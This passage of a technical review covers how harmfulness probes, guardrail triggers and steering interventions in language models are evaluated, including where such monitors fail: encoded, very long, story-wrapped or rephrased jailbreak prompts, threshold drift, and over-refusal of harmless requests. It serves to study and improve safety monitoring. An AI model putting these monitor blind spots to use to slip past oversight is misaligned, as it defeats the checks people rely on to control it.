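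These limits depend on the number of independent cases, and ten rewordings of one request are closer to one case than to ten. The limits also apply only to inputs like those in the test.

### When the inputs change

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes that detect harmful prompts still work on prompts from new sources. They fitted probes in seven models to separate ordinary instructions from one of two collections of harmful prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same sources, but they report that it fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets.

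That range combines two kinds of error. Two of the new datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench, contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is recall. The third, Dolly, contains only harmless prompts, and accuracy there fell by just 4 to 21 points. The table shows the best result and two of the worst.

| Model | Accuracy on the original sources | False positives on Dolly | Recall on HarmBench | Recall on AdvBench |
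|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The last two probes fired more often on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. One likely reason is that the harmful prompts used for fitting were mostly questions, while the harmless ones were mostly instructions. HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of instructions, so a probe that had learned to detect questions would classify their prompts as harmless.

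Other experiments by Wang and colleagues support this explanation. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original sources. The researchers also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep their form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions, but at most 17% after GPT-4o rephrased them. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96% of the time, so the failure was in what the probes had learned.

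Low recall on new data can have two causes. The detector may no longer rank harmful inputs above harmless ones, or it may still rank them well but all the scores have shifted relative to the threshold. Moving the threshold can fix only the second problem.

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports both AUROC and F1 for a harmfulness score based on a model's attention patterns. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests, AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850, while F1 at the original threshold fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Changing only the threshold raised F1 to 0.664. Part of the drop in F1 came from a different mix of harmful and harmless prompts, which does not affect AUROC. The mix also does not affect the paper's second result. A threshold set for a fixed false-positive rate on the original harmless prompts caught 3% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, while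 the best threshold for the new data would have caught 25%.

With other changes to the prompts, no threshold separates harmful from harmless ones well. When Luo and colleagues encoded every prompt in base64, which turns text into a string of unfamiliar characters, AUROC fell to 0.51. In similar tests where they encoded only the harmful prompts, AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89, because the encoding itself distinguished them from the harmless ones. Anyone testing a trigger on translated, encoded or lengthened prompts should therefore change the harmless prompts in the same way.

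Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, also found a threshold that did not transfer to another benchmark. Tsatsos fitted probes in four models on XSTest, which pairs requests such as killing a Python process with ones such as killing a person. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. The probes' default threshold caught 59% to 81% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, but also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. The 90% threshold was evidently much stricter than the default. That would be expected if Tsatsos set it on the same prompts used to fit the probes, since probes are usually overconfident on those.

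A model update can also move the operating point. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless updates changed the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold but barely changed AUROC.

Some thresholds are more stable. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) recalibrated a trigger separately on six benchmarks, and the threshold for a 1% firing rate stayed between 3.18 and 4.12. But when a threshold lies among the highest scores, even a small change in it can greatly change how often the trigger fires, so it is more useful to take the threshold from one benchmark and count how often the trigger fires on another.

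### Probes that generalise better

Fitting the probe on all datasets but one and testing it on the one left out can reveal such failures before release. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) did this with 18 datasets and four models. Ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from every dataset into both fitting and testing, gave an AUROC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher. A classifier could also identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, so a probe could learn the style of a dataset instead of harmfulness.

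David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used the same kind of test on a method meant to generalise better. After the user's message, they add a short instruction that asks the model to classify the input. They read the hidden state at the end of that instruction, then remove the instruction so that it doesn't affect the reply. One version names the classes "malicious" and "benign", while another calls them just "A" and "B".

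The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on datasets left out of the fitting. Recall is at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Dataset left out | AUROC: no instruction | AUROC: A/B | AUROC: named classes | Recall: no instruction | Recall: A/B | Recall: named classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.809 | 0.900 | 0.911 | 24.2% | 4.5% | 44.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 0.917 | 0.946 | 0.961 | 18.0% | 10.5% | 42.7% |
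| AdvBench | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.996 | 77.7% | 36.5% | 94.4% |
| Average of nine | 0.898 | 0.934 | 0.936 | 30.9% | 22.5% | 50.5% |

With named classes, the instruction raised average recall by about 20 points in Llama and 24 in Gemma 4 12B, though by only 4.5 in Qwen 3.5 9B. This is good evidence that the collapse Wang and colleagues found is not inevitable. But the best probe still missed about half of the harmful prompts in new datasets at this strict threshold.

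The results for the A/B version show that AUROC can be a poor guide to recall. In Llama, the A/B version's average AUROC was almost the same as with named classes, but its recall was less than half as high and lower than with no instruction. On HarmBench, AUROC rose by 9 points while recall fell from 24.2% to 4.5%.

Averages can also hide a trigger that has almost stopped working on one kind of input. One example is Mosscap, a set of 2,000 prompt-injection attempts. In Qwen, recall on this set was 14.9% without the instruction and 0.5% with the instruction naming the classes, although the AUROC with named classes was 0.902.

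### How Google DeepMind tested its Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues planned from the start to test their probes on different kinds of input. They fitted the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but chose thresholds using only short attacks and short ordinary prompts. They used very long prompts, known jailbreaks and automated red teaming only for testing. For the red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story, and an automatic check confirmed that the response was still harmful.

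The ordinary traffic also differed between steps. The fitting and test prompts came from different Google products. The prompts used to choose thresholds excluded coding, while the test prompts were all about coding. The researchers also removed 1,711 of 2,147 long-context attacks after finding that these were built from requests in the fitting data.

The table gives the share of attacks that three probes missed.

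| Attacks | Used for fitting? | Used for the threshold? | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | yes | yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Several turns | yes | no | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% |
| Very long | no | no | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks | no | no | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Automated red teaming | no | no | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% |

The attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight. It did about as well as the probe the researchers finally selected on short attacks and known jailbreaks, and it raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts. But it missed seven in eight long attacks, a failure the other tests didn't reveal. Its weights must still add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so it is vulnerable to the same dilution as the linear probe.

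The selected probe calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so a harmful passage keeps its score however long the prompt is. But false alarms become more likely as a prompt gets longer, just as they do over an agent's steps, because every extra token is another chance for a high score. One probe that used the highest-scoring tokens caught all the long attacks but fired on 82% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe.

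This result shows that a better probe design can replace fitting on difficult inputs, at least when the difficulty is their length. An attention probe fitted on long prompts did slightly better overall, but training it took 22 times the resources. The design helped much less with red teaming, where the selected probe still missed 42.5% of attacks.

The figures for the selected probe may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose its design after comparing results on these test sets. It is also unclear how many long attacks the figures are based on. An appendix lists 1,718, but the published percentages fit a set of 231 much better. If the probe missed 7 of 231, its true miss rate could be from about 1% to 6%.

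### A procedure for testing a trigger

1. Fix the unit before collecting any scores. It should be whatever an intervention would interrupt, such as a request, a conversation or a whole task with retries. If a unit contains several chances to fire, give it its highest score. Put related units, such as rewordings of one request, on the same side of every split.

2. Hold out whole categories and whole sources. For a trigger against cyberattacks, this could mean leaving out all phishing requests in one round and everything from one benchmark in another. Include harmless inputs that resemble the harmful ones, and apply any translation, encoding or added length to both classes.

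3. Choose the threshold on separate calibration data and lock it. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, Gao takes the highest score of 59 independent harmless units, or the second-highest of 100. If there are too few units, report that no threshold could be certified. Run the test once and keep failed runs in the record. If the result leads to a new threshold or detector, test that on new data.

4. Report counts with intervals, separately for each category and source. If a trigger catches every prompt in 19 equal categories and none in the twentieth, its overall recall is 95%. With 20 prompts in that last category, the zero count means that recall there is probably below 14%.

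At the 10% false-alarm limit on AgentDojo, Gao's last-token detector raised 14 false alarms in 75 cases, with a 95% interval of 10.6% to 29.3%. The whole interval is above the limit, so the threshold failed on those inputs. The detector caught 20 of 38 positive cases, but the interval of 35.8% to 69.0% is too wide to give more than a rough estimate of its recall.

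## Checking that detection changes the response

A trigger can pass all of these tests and still leave the model's responses unchanged. This can happen when a developer steers with a probe's direction, assuming that a direction that reveals a property also controls it.

### Perfect detection of invented places

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tested Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions, 50 about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe on its hidden states separated the two sets of questions with an AUROC of 1.000.

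The researchers then compared two detection directions with a refusal direction. They computed the first detection direction as the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups. They computed the second from the unembedding matrix, taking the rows for words that open a cautious reply, such as "Unfortunately", minus the rows for words that open a confident one, such as "The". They built the refusal direction from the same matrix by contrasting words such as "cannot" with words such as "Yes". The cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12 (an angle of about 83 degrees) for the word-based detection direction and −0.06 for the averaged one.

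Adding the averaged direction to the hidden state made the model refuse less often, when a developer would want it to refuse more often. The word-based detection direction partly worked, reducing invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

The cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 in four models, which Galeone and colleagues regard as a stable property of such models. But the directions are built from overlapping word lists. Both add the row for "I" and subtract the row for "The", while the row for "It" is added in one and subtracted in the other. If all the rows had the same length and were perpendicular to each other, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. The small positive value may therefore reflect the choice of words more than anything the models have in common.

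The result was very different for output format. When asked for JSON, the model always wrapped its answer in code-block markers. The row for an opening brace minus the row for the marker gave a direction that separated wrapped answers from unwrapped ones. Adding this direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the markers every time, while adding any of 100 random directions had no effect.

Galeone and colleagues warn against concluding from a small angle that a behaviour is easy to steer. In the format case, the angle is zero only because they used one vector for both detection and steering, and a format direction computed from hidden states is nearly perpendicular to that vector. Llama 3.2 1B has a cosine of 0.20, much like Gemma's, but refuses every question about invented entities. How well the steering direction worked as a detector did distinguish the two cases, with an AUROC close to 1 for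 format and about 0.7 for invented entities.

They also tried a direction rotated 15 degrees from detection towards refusal. On a harder set of questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obvious inventions and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. This improvement is useful, but the rotation may not have caused it, because the researchers did not test the unrotated directions on the harder set, and in an earlier test with 20 invented entities, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave a refusal rate of 80% to 90%.

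Other work has found directions that both detect a condition and change the response. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features detected whether the model recognised an entity, and could also steer it to refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. But Galeone and colleagues amplified one such feature by a factor of up to 50 without producing any extra refusals. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) suggests an explanation. Most of the features it examined in two Gemma models either responded to inputs or affected outputs, and few did both, so a feature chosen because it detects well will probably steer badly.

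### Why the best detector can be a poor lever

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first differs by 4 on average between true and false statements, and the second differs by 1. Their standard deviations within each class are 10 and 0.25. If the two numbers are independent and normally distributed within each class, the best linear detector relies almost entirely on the second number and has an AUROC of 0.998. The difference between the class averages, (4, 1), points mainly along the first number and has an AUROC of only 0.62 when used as a detector. The two directions are 76 degrees apart. If the later layers mostly use the first number, adding the detector's direction will hardly affect the answer.

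Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this effect in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They moved gradually from one kind of direction to the other with the formula

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ describes how hidden states vary within a class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ favours detection, and a very large λ gives the direction of Δμ. To keep the comparison fair, they chose strengths at which every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

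The best detectors had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best detector shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as Δμ. So reusing a probe's direction for steering sometimes works, but a developer has to test it for each behaviour.

Sadeghi and Becker also built a conditional intervention. A probe flagged trivia questions that the model would probably get wrong, and a separate vector pushed it towards answering "I don't know". Compared with applying the vector to every question, the trigger had to keep at least 80% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors and lose no more than half as many correct answers. It met both requirements only in Qwen. In Llama, it kept only 65% of the extra abstentions, and in Gemma it kept 95%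 but prevented almost none of the loss of correct answers.

The system's other weakness was that its vector had little effect on errors the model repeated consistently. Applying the vector to every question raised abstentions by only 2 to 5 percentage points on these errors, compared with 18 to 44 points on errors the model made hesitantly, so a better trigger could not have fixed the problem.

The detector's own score is a poor check on whether an intervention has worked. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B into sparse-autoencoder features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answer of "True" or "False". Over five runs, removing features on both lists changed 10.5% of answers on average, while removing the same number of features found only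 on the probe's list changed 5.9%. In the main experiment, though, the probe-only features changed the probe's score about five times as much as the shared features did. An evaluator who only reran the probe would have thought the probe-only features were more important.

Sometimes the signal reaches the output, but the model's cut-off is in the wrong place. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "yes" every time it had to judge whether a conclusion was valid, so it was right half the time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the gap between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" already had an AUROC of 0.887. Fitting one threshold to that gap raised accuracy to 81%. The output scores are therefore worth checking before building a steering vector.

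### Probes that fit any labels

A high AUROC can also overstate what a detector has found. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.982 for a probe that detects medical hazards in Qwen 2.5 7B, although the model's own answers flagged only 45% of the hazards. They describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but AUROC and recall are different quantities, so the subtraction has no clear meaning.

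The probe could also have scored well by detecting the source of each text. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A detector based only on a text's source would have an AUROC of 0.83. The steering results don't depend on this probe score. The best vector corrected 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed and caused it to miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

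*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports two controls that show a more basic problem with relying on probe accuracy. Frank used probes to distinguish 24 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, from 24 matched questions on other subjects. In nine open models from five developers, the probes were 100% accurate at every layer tested. In the first control, probes that separated food from technology in Qwen3 8B did equally well. In the second, Frank shuffled the political labels at random, and accuracy was still 100% from layer 3 onwards.

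A probe on Qwen3 8B can fit any set of 48 labels exactly, including meaningless ones, unless some of the hidden states are redundant. The probe has 4,096 weights, one for each dimension of the hidden state, so fitting the labels means solving 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns.

Testing on held-out prompts removes this advantage. There, probes trained on shuffled labels were right about half the time, while probes trained on the true labels were right 73% to 100% of the time. Frank also held out one whole political topic at a time, and accuracy across eight models was 93.8% to 100% at the best layer. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. In GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, accuracy was 94.8% at the best layer but averaged 78.8% over a range of layers fixed in advance. Two of the topics also had only one sensitive question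 each.

Both controls take minutes to run. If a probe with shuffled labels scores above chance on held-out data, information has leaked between the fitting and test sets. If a food-and-technology probe scores as well as the safety probe, the safety probe's score is not evidence that the model treats the safety topic specially. Galeone and colleagues tested their entity probe by leaving out one prompt at a time, so shuffled labels would not have matched its perfect score. But the fitting set still contained very similar prompts to each one left out.

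### From detection to refusal inside the model

Models can also separate detecting harm from deciding to refuse by position in the text. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that hidden states at the last token of a request mainly reflect whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, just before the reply, they mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. Harmless requests that a model wrongly refused still looked harmless at the earlier position. The step between the two positions, where the model turns detection into a decision, can therefore go wrong even when detection is right.

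Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, searched for the parts of the model responsible for refusal. The attention part of each layer consists of separate units called *heads*, and Qwen3 8B has 1,152 of them in total. According to Frank, information about sensitive content forms in layers 15 and 16, one head in layer 17 starts the move towards refusal, and heads in later layers amplify it. Frank calls the layer 17 head a gate, but it is part of the trained model and nobody set a threshold for it.

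The main test swaps activations between two matched prompts, one sensitive and one ordinary. Frank first measured how much less likely the model was to give the ordinary prompt's answer after the sensitive prompt. The swap then went in both directions:

- To test whether a head is necessary, Frank ran the sensitive prompt but gave the head the activation it had on the ordinary prompt. If the gap shrinks, the head was carrying something that mattered.
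- To test whether it is sufficient, Frank ran the ordinary prompt with the head's activation from the sensitive one. If the model moves away from its ordinary answer, that activation can help start the process.

A head that only amplifies should pass the necessity test and have little effect in the sufficiency test. The starting head in Qwen passed both, but its effects were only 1.13% and 0.34% of the gap. These effects are unlikely to be due to chance, since none of 10,000 randomised versions of the data gave as high a combined score. The two effects were 3.37% and 3.31% in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and 8.45% and 1.34% in Gemma 2 2B. Frank applied the swap to only ten candidates in Qwen, so other heads could matter as much.

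Frank also tested whether later heads depend on the starting head. Removing the starting head's contribution weakened five of the six later heads tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma. In Qwen, the starting head ranked 292nd by direct effect on the output, so selecting heads by that measure would have missed it.

These internal effects did not reliably change what the models wrote. When Frank disturbed only the starting head in Phi, people counted 32 refusals in 33 responses, down from 33. Refusal seems to depend on many heads across several layers, and a measurable change inside the model is not evidence of a different response.

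### What a refusal count leaves out

Frank's earlier study compared responses to the same sensitive questions in Chinese. People labelled 32 responses from each of four models, and a response could have more than one label.

| Model | Held-out probe accuracy | Refusal | Evasion | Propaganda | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.0% | 0% | 12% | 94% | 3% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 93.8% | 0% | 41% | 78% | 0% |
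| GLM-4 9B | 94.8% | 12% | 3% | 0% | 88% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 0% | 59% | 9% | 34% |

All four models detected the topic well but responded very differently. An audit that counted only refusals would have ranked GLM-4 as the most restrictive, although the model gave by far the most accurate answers.

Counting refusals can also give the wrong trend over time. On 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, Qwen 2.5 7B refused one (6%), the later Qwen3 8B refused four (25%), and two Qwen 3.5 models refused none. Across these three generations, an automated judge's score for slant towards the Chinese government's position rose from 4.33 to 4.83 to 5.00, the maximum. All the models scored about 1 on matched questions about Western events. The sample is small and nobody checked the top scores against human ratings, but the fall in refusals from Qwen3 to Qwen 3.5 did not mean that the models had become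 more open.

Evaluating a conditional intervention requires sorting responses into at least four classes. The table illustrates them using the earlier question about how a well-known data breach happened.

| Class | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines and provides nothing of what the user asked for | "I can't help with that" |
| Evasion | Talks about something nearby | General advice on strong passwords |
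| Altered content | Appears to answer, but leaves out or changes something important | An account that omits how the attackers got in |
| Full answer | Provides what the user asked for | An accurate account of the breach |

Altered content is the hardest to spot because the response may read well on its own. The evaluator needs a checked reference answer or a list of facts that a full answer should contain, as well as a separate label for harm. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) points out that a response that doesn't refuse has not necessarily complied.

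The label should depend on what the response provides. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, note that models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer, or promise an answer but don't give one. A search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" mislabels both cases. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also describes fixed rules as inadequate for soft refusals and partial help.

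As in tests of the trigger, the prompts should include harmless ones that resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 250 of these and 200 unsafe prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes 18 types of such prompts, including dangerous verbs with harmless targets, historical discussion and fiction. Its prompts are for training, and its filter keeps only those that the target model already answers properly. This filter is useful for testing whether an intervention adds refusals, but the test would miss refusals the model already makes.

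The check should also use enough prompts. When Frank screened models from many developers with 8 sensitive prompts each, Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese topics 88 percentage points more than matched Western ones. With 32 prompts, the difference was 9 points.

### Checking the judge against people

Evaluators usually have a language model assign these labels, and its errors can be larger than the effect they want to measure. In Frank's earlier study, a person and three automated judges labelled the same 96 responses. The person found evasion in 16% of them, while two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, found it in 32% and 45%. Gemini labelled 43 responses as evasive, and the person agreed on only 14. Most of the other 29 were incomplete or vague answers.

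Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction for such errors:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

Here t is the share of real cases that the judge catches, and f is the share of other responses that it wrongly labels as cases. The person in Frank's study found 15 evasive responses, so for Gemini t is 14/15, or 93%, and f is 29/81, or 36%. This judge would label 36% of responses as evasive for a model that never evaded anything. If it labeled 40% of a new system's responses as evasive, the corrected rate would be about 7%. This estimate is rough because, with 81 responses, f could be anywhere from 26% to 47%, which would put the true rate between 0 and about 20%.

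The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new responses, but an intervention can change them. If it makes answers vaguer, Gemini will probably mislabel more of them as evasive, and measured evasion will rise even though actual evasion has not. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models without justification. The same caution applies to using one set for runs with and without an intervention.

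*SARSteer* (2025) studies refusal steering in models that accept audio input. Its judge called 43 of 314 safe responses unsafe and only 3 of 186 unsafe ones safe. The paper concludes that steering worked even better than the reported scores suggest. That would follow if the judge erred equally often with and without steering, but the published counts combine steered and unsteered responses, so readers can't check this.

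Automated judges can also undercount refusals, as they did in Frank's later study, especially for Phi. A judge that identifies refusals well may still mislabel other kinds of response. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), an automated judge matched a person's labels on 18 of 21 refusals but on only 5 of 27 responses that gave safe help instead of what the user had asked for. It labelled 15 of the other 22 as full compliance.

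People also disagree about the intermediate response classes. In *MUSE* (2026), two human raters judging whether responses fully complied had a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. At least two people should therefore label the checking sample without knowing which responses came from the modified model, and a third should settle their disagreements. The sample needs enough responses from every class, with and without the intervention, to estimate the judge's errors separately for each combination.

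## Telling a silent trigger from an ineffective intervention

Careful labelling shows whether an intervention has changed a system's responses. If they haven't changed, the labels don't show whether the trigger stayed off or the intervention ran and had no effect.

### How both failures can produce the same score

Sethi's formula for net change also works for scores that rise or fall by any amount. Let π be the share of inputs that need help, r the recall (not the repair rate, as before) and f the false-positive rate. Let e be the average rise in score when the trigger fires on an input that needs help, and c the average fall when it fires on one that doesn't. Every input belongs to one of four groups:

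| Input | Trigger | Share of all inputs | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs help | Fires | π·r | +e |
| Needs help | Stays off | π·(1 − r) | 0 |
| Needs no help | Fires | (1 − π)·f | −c |
| Needs no help | Stays off | (1 − π)·(1 − f) | 0 |

Multiplying each share by its change and adding the results gives the net change:

G = π·r·e − (1 − π)·f·c

Suppose r = 0.9, f = 0.02, e = 0.8 and c = 0.1. On a test set where half the inputs need help, G = 0.360 − 0.001 = 0.359. In traffic where only 2 in 1,000 inputs need help, G = 0.00144 − 0.001996, or about −0.0006. A trigger that never fires has r = f = 0, so its G is 0, which is higher than the working trigger's G in that traffic.

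In 100,000 requests from that traffic, the working trigger fires correctly on 180 and wrongly on 1,996, or about 11 wrong firings for each correct one. With e = 0.8 and c = 0.1, a correct firing offsets only eight wrong ones, so the system does more harm than good. The same trigger would do more good than harm if the operator would accept 20 needless refusals to stop one attack.

The negative score therefore depends on the weights as much as on the trigger. The score doesn't mean that a trigger that never fires is safe, because such a trigger leaves all 200 harmful requests untouched. If the operator wouldn't switch the system off because of this score, the weights don't reflect what it wants. The operator should set the weights before seeing the results, or it could choose them to justify either decision. A stricter threshold may also score better than both options. With a recall of 0.5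 and a false-positive rate of 0.001, the net change is about +0.0007.

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct can fall sharply as the event becomes rarer, even if the detector doesn't change. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that, at a false-positive rate of 10%, 25% of a detector's alarms were correct when 5% of an agent's runs failed, but only 6% were correct when 1% failed. Both figures imply a recall of about 63%.

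A score near zero can have other causes. The intervention may do nothing, so that e and c are both zero, or its benefits and harms may cancel out. An evaluator needs more than one run to tell these cases apart.

### Five runs and what each isolates

The table applies the formula to five runs, assuming that the intervention gains 0.8 on every input that needs help and loses 0.1 on every other input.

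| Run | What it isolates | Net change, π = 0.5 | Net change, π = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | The starting point | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered | The whole system | 0.359 | −0.0006 |
| Always-on | The intervention, without the trigger | 0.350 | −0.0982 |
| Trigger given the true labels | The most that better detection could achieve | 0.400 | 0.0016 |
| Random firing at the same rate | The value of choosing inputs well | 0.161 | −0.0021 |

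The random run fires on a share q = π·r + (1 − π)·f of all inputs, so its expected net change is q times that of the always-on run. In the realistic traffic, the trigger removes more than 99% of the always-on loss. On the balanced set, it adds only 0.009 to the always-on score, so an evaluator who used only that set might conclude that the trigger is hardly worth having. The trigger also beats random firing in the realistic traffic, so it selects inputs well, but not well enough to make up for its false positives under these weights.

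If the model is deterministic and the trigger decides once per prompt, the evaluator needs to generate only two sets of responses, one from the unmodified model and one with the intervention always on, and log the trigger's decision on each prompt. Picking one of the two responses for each prompt then reproduces the other three runs. Running the real triggered system is still worthwhile, because a mismatch with the assembled responses would reveal a fault in the code that connects the trigger to the intervention.

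If a system has several switches, as Fereidouni and colleagues' method does, the evaluator can remove them one at a time until only the always-on arm is left.

The always-on run needs both inputs that should trigger the intervention and inputs that should not. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) used steering to make a small Qwen model decline maths problems that have no solution. Without a trigger, strong steering also raised the share of solvable problems it declined from 1% to roughly 60–80%. A test on unsolvable problems alone would have missed this increase. Adding a trigger removed most of the increase.

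The true-label run shows whether a better detector is worth building. *Think Only When Needed* (2026) tested a robot-control model that could send a decision through a slower process. Routing by true labels halved the calls to that process and left successes unchanged at 2,826 in 3,000 cases, so perfect detection would save computation but would not make the robot more successful.

The same work shows how a trigger that rarely fires can look good. Using the slower process every time scored 1.53 points below never using it. A learned trigger allowed it on 2 of 36 held-out cases and had a success rate of 91.8%. Fixed and random rules that allowed it on 32 cases scored 90.1% to 91.0%. Since the slower process lowered scores on average, the learned trigger may have scored higher just by firing less. A random rule that fired on 2 cases would have tested this.

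True labels set a ceiling only if the intervention helps the inputs labelled as needing it and no others. *Precision on Demand* (2026) instead bases its ceiling on the size of the error. Its small model runs with low-precision weights and switches to higher precision at uncertain steps. The ideal trigger ranks steps by the actual difference between the low- and high-precision predictions.

### Firing at random

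*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes two ways to build a random run, using either a separate draw for every token or a single draw for the whole sequence. The evaluator should use the same unit as the trigger. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of which inputs are steered with the effect of how the steering is spread across tokens.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) illustrates what this control can reveal. A steering vector made Qwen3 1.7B check its reasoning less often, which saved tokens but sometimes removed a check that would have corrected a mistake. Vitenko therefore fitted a probe to predict, at each paragraph break, whether a useful check was about to start. When the probe fired, the system suspended steering at that break and the next three.

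The probe had an AUROC of 0.84. At the chosen threshold, it fired on 10% of paragraph breaks in held-out reasoning and caught 36.6% of the breaks that came before useful checks, compared with the 10% that random firing would have caught. But only about 0.5% of all breaks came before a useful check, so about 98% of the firings were false positives.

As a control, Vitenko suspended steering at random, also in blocks of four breaks, and matched the share of unsteered breaks (28.2%, against 27.8% with the probe). The table shows the results on 400 hard maths problems.

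| Measure | Probe | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.75% | 87.75% |
| Tokens saved compared with no steering | 20.1% | 29.5% |
| Useful checks per answer | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Redundant checks per answer | 7.6 | 2.9 |

The probe preserved twice as many useful checks as random suspension, but also 2.6 times as many redundant ones. It clearly saved fewer tokens, while the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (95% interval from −2.7 to +0.6 points). Without the random run, an evaluator could easily have credited the probe with any accuracy gained from steering less.

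Eshraghi and colleagues' results show that random firing is not always this hard to beat. Both studies ran their controls during generation, which matters because steering changes the text that follows. *Precision on Demand* calculated its random control only from recorded text, so its results don't show how much better than random its trigger would be in use.

### Keeping the trigger and changing the intervention

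Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, instead kept the trigger the same and changed the steering direction. They studied small agents that asked clarifying questions about requests that were already clear. Their trigger fired when one probe indicated that the request was clear and another predicted that the model would ask anyway.

In three tests of 200 scenarios each, steering Qwen 2.5 3B reduced failures from 91 to 24, from 86 to 17 and from 95 to 16. Two other directions under the same trigger had little effect, so the improvement depended on the direction as well as the trigger. In Gemma 2 2B, however, a direction for question style reduced a simulated supervisor's workload by 89%, while the direction meant to control asking reduced it by 63%. Testing only the intended direction would have understated what the trigger could achieve in that model.

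Zavattari and colleagues conclude that the selectivity comes from the trigger, which they say almost never fires off target. The evidence that it fires so rarely is thin. It fired on 2 of 36 unrelated test items (5.6%), but those 36 were 12 items tested three times each. Even if all 36 were independent, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

### When the trigger catches only the easy cases

The triggered run measures e only on inputs where the trigger fired. Suppose 60 of 100 harmful requests are blunt and 40 are disguised. The unmodified model refuses none of them. When applied, the intervention makes the model refuse 90% of the blunt requests and 30% of the disguised ones. If the trigger catches 54 blunt requests and 6 disguised ones, its recall is 60%, and the intervention works on 84% of the requests caught.

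A developer might lower the threshold to catch all 100 requests and expect 84 refusals. The always-on arm would produce only 66, because the intervention works on 39% of the requests the trigger had missed.

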